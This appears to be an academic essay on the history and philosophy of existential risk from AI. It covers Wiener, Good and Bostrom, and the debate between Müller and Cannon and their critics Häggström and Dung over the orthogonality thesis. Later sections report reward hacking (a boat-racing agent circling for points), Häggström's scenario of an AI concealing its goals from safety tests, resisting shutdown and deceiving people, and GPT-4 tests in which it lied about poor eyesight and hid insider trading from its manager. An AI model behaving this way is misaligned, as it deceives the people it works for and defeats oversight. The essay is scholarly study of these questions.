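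The argument does not require superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so doubts about whether anyone can build one do little to weaken it. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time. But he thought greater ability would make things worse, and he compared machines to slaves to explain why. A slave owner wants slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. As machines improve, he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw comes "nearer and nearer".

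Wiener thus took Butler much more seriously in 1960 than in 1954, probably because learning machines had improved. In 1954 he called the technique of building them "still very imperfect", and by 1960 one of them had beaten its programmer. This is a good example of technology driving ethics, arguably better than some that Müller uses, because one person changed his mind within six years as the technology changed.

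In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added that designers of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step, whereas people normally look a little way ahead and adjust as they go. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He also doubted "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because they help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. He used the example of an unrecognised danger that could exterminate the human race to illustrate the limits of safety devices, not to make a forecast about machines. In the same book, he called overpopulation by far the most serious danger of the moment.

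Wiener also still worried about misuse. He attacked "gadget worshipers", who like machines because a machine never talks back and they can blame it for a terrible decision. He expected the official who starts the next atomic war to ease his conscience by blaming a machine.

### From Wiener to Bostrom

For the rest of the 1960s, Müller discusses Weizsäcker and Putnam. Weizsäcker's fear of "anonymous powers" fits Dubarle's state well, since a citizen controlled by a calculating bureaucracy may find no person to hold responsible. His remedy, an oath for scientists, suggests that he was thinking mainly of misuse. An oath can stop a scientist from working for a tyrant, but it does less to prevent harm from a machine whose makers meant well. Müller adds that Weizsäcker soon became founding director of a Max Planck Institute for research into life in a scientific and technical world, so state funders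 evidently thought the subject deserved an institute.

Müller treats Putnam's 1964 essay on robots as the start of a discussion about how robots and AI systems relate to humans. He says this discussion has seen a "revival" in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book on the singularity and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. The connection is loose, because Putnam's essay is about a robot's mind and rights and has little to do with danger, while Bostrom asks what a machine might do to people.

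Kurzweil and Bostrom also make an odd pair, because Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity while Bostrom expected great danger. Kurzweil argued from the steady doubling of computing power for the singularity claim, which is that AI may reach superintelligence and then be out of human control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicted that supercomputers would match human capacity by 2010 and that the singularity would come by 2045.

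A better ancestor for both is the British statistician I. J. Good, whom the chapter does not mention. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

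Good raised in a proviso the problem that Wiener had spent an article on five years earlier. He added the idea of a machine that improves its own design, which Wiener's argument lacks. Together, their arguments contain most of what Bostrom later used. Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips even though this harms everyone, closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory.

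The chapter also leaves out Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give some decisions to computers, however capable computers become. He also worried about large programs that nobody fully understood any more, a concern close to Wiener's in 1960. The book came out in the year Maner proposed computer ethics as a field, so including Weizenbaum would have linked the early warnings to the discipline.

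### Did the issue "not exist at all"?

In his introduction, Müller separates old issues that digital technology has changed, such as surveillance, from new ones that "did not exist at all". His examples of new issues are automated weapons, search engines, automated decision-making and existential risk from AI.

If he means that nobody had thought of the things on the list, only search engines clearly belong there. Dubarle described automated decision-making in 1948. Wiener discussed automated weapons in 1960 and believed simple ones were probably already in use. In 1863 Butler imagined the rule of machines, and in 1965 Good considered how AI might actually bring it about. None of them had the modern concept of existential risk, but Wiener's war machine could destroy a nation, and Good saw that control would be a problem.

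Müller might mean instead that there was no practical problem because the technology did not exist. This reading fits search engines but not existential risk. The superintelligence that is supposed to cause that risk did not exist in 2022 either, so by this standard the issue still did not exist when he put it on the list.

Müller's best reply is that these were warnings and not yet topics of a discipline. Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper, and Wiener wrote as a worried mathematician. Neither had a body of scholars to answer objections and refine the argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller calls the ethics of AI and robotics "a very young discipline", with its first conference on AI ethics in 2012 and its first book on superintelligence in 2014. This reply also removes most of the tension with "revival", since the conversation that revived was an older one about humans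 and robots, and scholars could have added existential risk to it later.

But this reply sets a stricter standard than the chapter uses elsewhere. Müller traces privacy to a postal order of 1712 and an article of 1890, long before digital ethics was a discipline. If those count as part of its history, an article in *Science* about learning machines should count too. He could answer that the 1890 article led to a continuous body of work on privacy, while concern about machines came and went. That may be right, but existential risk would then be an old issue with an interrupted history rather than one that did not exist.

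Müller knew at least part of this history. The 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which the chapter cites, already names Butler, Good, and Karel Čapek. Čapek's 1920 play introduced the word "robot" and ends in a robot uprising. The 2026 version keeps all three names. In both versions, the short history of the fear goes from Butler and Čapek to Good and omits Wiener.

Müller may have left them out of the chapter for lack of space, or because the handbook covers existential risk elsewhere. But in the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that there is little history of AI ethics or of digital ethics, and he refers readers to his own chapter for the history of digital ethics. Its readers will learn that Wiener feared manipulation, but not that he also feared losing control of a machine that learns.

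## Whether existential risk belongs at the centre of AI ethics

Müller helped bring existential risk into the field whose history he wrote. According to PAIR, he held a research fellowship at Oxford from 2011 to 2015. In December 2012 he helped organise AGI-Impacts there, a conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. He counts it as the first conference on AI ethics, though one could dispute that, since the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. If he is right, the field's first conference was about existential risk, so the topic did not distract an established field from its proper business.

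Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked AI experts when machines would reach roughly human level. The experts gave a 50% chance by 2040–50, as Müller and Cannon note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). Some respondents had been at the Oxford meeting, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do.

Müller and Bostrom's survey is now mainly of historical interest. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which published AI researchers gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. That date falls within Müller and Bostrom's range, but the 2023 question was about a more capable machine, and the previous year's survey in the same series had given a date of about 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for human-level AI was 2032 as of January 2024. Such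 forecasts have a poor record, so the shift towards earlier dates is probably more informative than any of the dates themselves.

### One argument and two senses of intelligence

Müller and Michael Cannon, his colleague at Eindhoven, reconstructed the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, people may build an AI that they cannot control and whose goals are incompatible with human survival. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

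Müller and Cannon think the two premises are true in different senses of "intelligence". The singularity claim uses what they call general intelligence, in which superintelligence is human intelligence increased in every respect. The orthogonality thesis uses what they call instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

Their chess example shows the difference. A chess program finds strong moves without considering whether winning is worthwhile. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game and let the child win, or may stop halfway through because something more important has come up. A programmer could reward the program for losing and it would become very good at losing, so it is easy to believe that its skill could serve any goal, but this is harder to believe of someone who can ask what the game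 is for.

If the two premises use "intelligence" differently, the conclusion does not follow. Using instrumental intelligence in both would remove the inconsistency, but Go programs already play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they evaluate only moves in the game. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. To realise this, the computer has to reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do that, and can even work out that killing its opponents would help, could not also work out that some things matter more than chess.

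The other way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence throughout. The machine could then reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. A defender could reply that no goal is better than any other, which leaves the machine nothing to discover, or that the machine might see what is right and not care. Müller and Cannon regard these replies as extra assumptions that need their own defence, and their critics have mostly tried to defend the second.

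### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which contests the claim that the argument needs two senses of "intelligence". Every aspect of intelligence he can think of could serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. That would include ethical reasoning, since a machine with the goal of making paperclips could study ethics to predict what people will do.

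Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he thinks that it would rarely change that goal. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because that is its only standard. Protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so it would keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

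Häggström gives a similar answer to Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go player is and is not supposed to have. The player is supposed to see that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it can consider the claim about killing and will reject it as false, because for this machine "utility" just means games won. This is less convincing than his argument about paperclips. Müller and Cannon meant that killing everyone is bad, not that it is bad for winning at Go, and the machine could understand that meaning too.

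Häggström grants that his reasoning mostly fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out, and he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity, since the true morality could require it to replace people with beings that feel more pleasure. He also admits that it is somewhat circular to assume a stable final goal while defending the view that such goals are possible.

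In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung, who works at the research centre Müller directs, disputes the narrower inference that a system able to reason about morality will be moved by it. He grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher, but argues that if it only wants paperclips, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions or to change its goal because of them.

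Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must feel some motivation to do it. This view seems to support Müller and Cannon, but Dung argues that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, these philosophers can only conclude that it did not mean what it said, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

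Dung also draws on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for certain results and training makes it better at getting the reward. They can choose almost any reward, and the system's skill at getting it does not make it a better choice. Bales and colleagues describe a well-known case in which developers trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race.

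The boat example is weak evidence against Müller and Cannon, because they already accept the orthogonality thesis for systems that only pursue a given goal. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce a superintelligence's abilities whatever reward they used. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other. If they do, a very intelligent machine might normally end up with decent goals, even if bad ones remained possible.

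Müller and Cannon take people as their model of general intelligence and point out that people sometimes revise their goals. But Bales and colleagues object that history also offers examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without revising theirs. Occasional revision is enough to cast doubt on the orthogonality thesis, but safety would require it to happen much more reliably. Bales and colleagues also doubt that the danger depends on general intelligence. A system could acquire power if it were very good at a few useful things, such as persuasion, military technology and making money.

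The replies therefore refute the claim that a machine clever enough to escape control would also be wise enough to be harmless, but they do not show that a bad goal is likely. Müller and Cannon might accept more of this than their title suggests. They concede that highly capable instrumental AI can do great damage "if designed or used badly", and that this might be a catastrophic risk, a term that covers very large and lasting harm short of extinction. They deny only that it would come from a superintelligence or a singularity, neither of which Wiener's war machine of 1960 needed. They add that they could well be wrong, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

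### Fanaticism and the "normal balance"

After examining whether the argument works, Müller turned to how much weight it should have. In *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* (2025), he argues that choosing between present and distant problems is a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both. The dilemma is real only in a situation so unusual that one kind of problem should dominate, which he calls an "ethical singularity". He thinks the only serious case for this has two premises: that the long term involves a significantly different ethical situation, and that this demands a kind of fanaticism. He finds little support for either.

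Fanaticism in this sense is the view that a large enough benefit outweighs a moderate and secure one, however unlikely the large benefit is. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that will certainly save 1,000 lives or a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a future in which 10<sup>15</sup> people will live. The expected value of the project is 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one million lives, a thousand times that of the programme. A fanatic funds the project, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If someone shows that the chance is a million times smaller, the fanatic can restore the expected value by imagining a future with a million times more people.

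Müller wants AI ethics to return to the "normal balance" of expected utility. But the calculation above is an ordinary expected-utility calculation, and it favours the long shot. To avoid this result, he needs a further rule, such as ignoring tiny probabilities or limiting how much value a future can have. He could also reject the numbers, as Loi, Angela Müller and Spielkamp (2025) do in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to policy that starts from speculation about AGI. They also criticise such reasoning for "false precision", because its mathematical form hides how little anyone knows. This is a fair objection to the figure of 10<sup>15</sup> lives, which nobody could have measured.

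The objection is weaker when the probabilities are larger. Häggström says he is not arguing from tiny probabilities, and in 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%. If that is right and eight billion people are alive when it happens, reducing the risk from 10% to 9.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, without counting later generations. Many people doubt the 10%, but someone who accepts an estimate of that size can act on it without being a fanatic, so Müller's criticism of fanaticism does not apply to them.

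His other premise is also harder to dismiss than he suggests. Unlike other harms, extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### Risk as a part of AI ethics

In his 2026 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller gives five reasons not to treat AI ethics entirely as a matter of risk. Some ethical considerations are not about consequences. Where consequences matter, people still have to decide how to evaluate them. Technical work on avoiding risks is not part of ethics, although he calls it a highly important task for society. Some of the harm is already happening, so "risk" is the wrong word for it. Finally, ethics should offer a positive vision of a future worth wanting.

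These are good reasons against making risk the whole subject, but they apply to every kind of risk, including the risk that a program treats loan applicants unfairly. They would also hold if extinction were quite likely, so they do not settle how much of the field's attention existential risk should get. Müller suggests that superintelligence may seem more central to people in affluent and peaceful societies, but this does not show that they are wrong to worry about it.

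Müller is noticeably more open to the worry in this entry than in the 2021 paper. He writes that if AI keeps progressing as it was in early 2026, the change will be as fundamental as the industrial revolution. He reports the argument he made with Cannon in one sentence, next to Dung's opposing view. He also mentions Herman Cappelen and colleagues, who argue that sceptics rely on "survival stories" that are just as speculative as the stories of destruction. He says philosophers who find compelling reasons to reject the argument for existential risk should still acknowledge that they might be wrong.

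### The case for putting existential risk first

In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair Müller's paper with one by Häggström. Häggström's paper, which he circulated in June 2024, makes a fuller case than his earlier reply.

Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that machines could surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if it had found the best possible brain, and engineers can use the human brain as a model. Machines might surpass us fairly soon. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast had a median about thirty years away, and by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. Progress could become much faster once AI systems can do AI research, as Good suggested in 1965.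 Häggström therefore wants people to stop calling the problem "long-term".

Häggström then argues that only a tiny fraction of possible goals give any priority to human welfare. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better if it stays switched on and acquires resources. If its goals conflict with human ones, it also has a reason to hide them until it is strong enough to win, so safety tests could show no problem until the catastrophe. It would not need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. He adds that no one had yet presented a convincing plan for giving such a machine the right goals.

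The weakest step in this case is the one from possible goals to actual ones. Developers train a machine for a purpose rather than picking its goals at random, and as Bales and colleagues note, the goals that matter are those future systems will really have. However, developers have less control over these goals than one might hope. In an experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. The system learned to pick up shields as protection, but it kept collecting them even where there were no monsters and the shields were useless, a goal the researchers had not chosen.

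Language models are more relevant to the philosophical dispute than the boat-racing program, because they can discuss ethics. Häggström mentions two tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In one, it got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by pretending to have poor eyesight. In the other, it played a stock trader, acted on an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. GPT-4 could easily have explained why lying and insider trading are wrong, so the tests support Dung's point that moral knowledge need not guide behaviour. They do not show that GPT-4 had a lasting goal of its own, or that a far more intelligent system would behave the same way. Müller and Cannon could still say that such a model had not really reflected on anything.

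Häggström does not want existential risk to replace the rest of AI ethics. The editors observe that he is much more worried about existential risk than Müller is, but that both think people can work on near-term and long-term risks together. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how likely an existential catastrophe is, and that probability can't be derived from the orthogonality thesis or from its critics' arguments.

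Another, more practical worry is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from problems such as bias and surveillance. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after two open letters had made existential risk front-page news, although other events that year may have contributed. In the other, an experiment, people became more willing to support work on AI's present harms after reading about the dangers of advanced AI. Neither study shows whether the two topics compete within a philosophy department, which may have only one post to fill.
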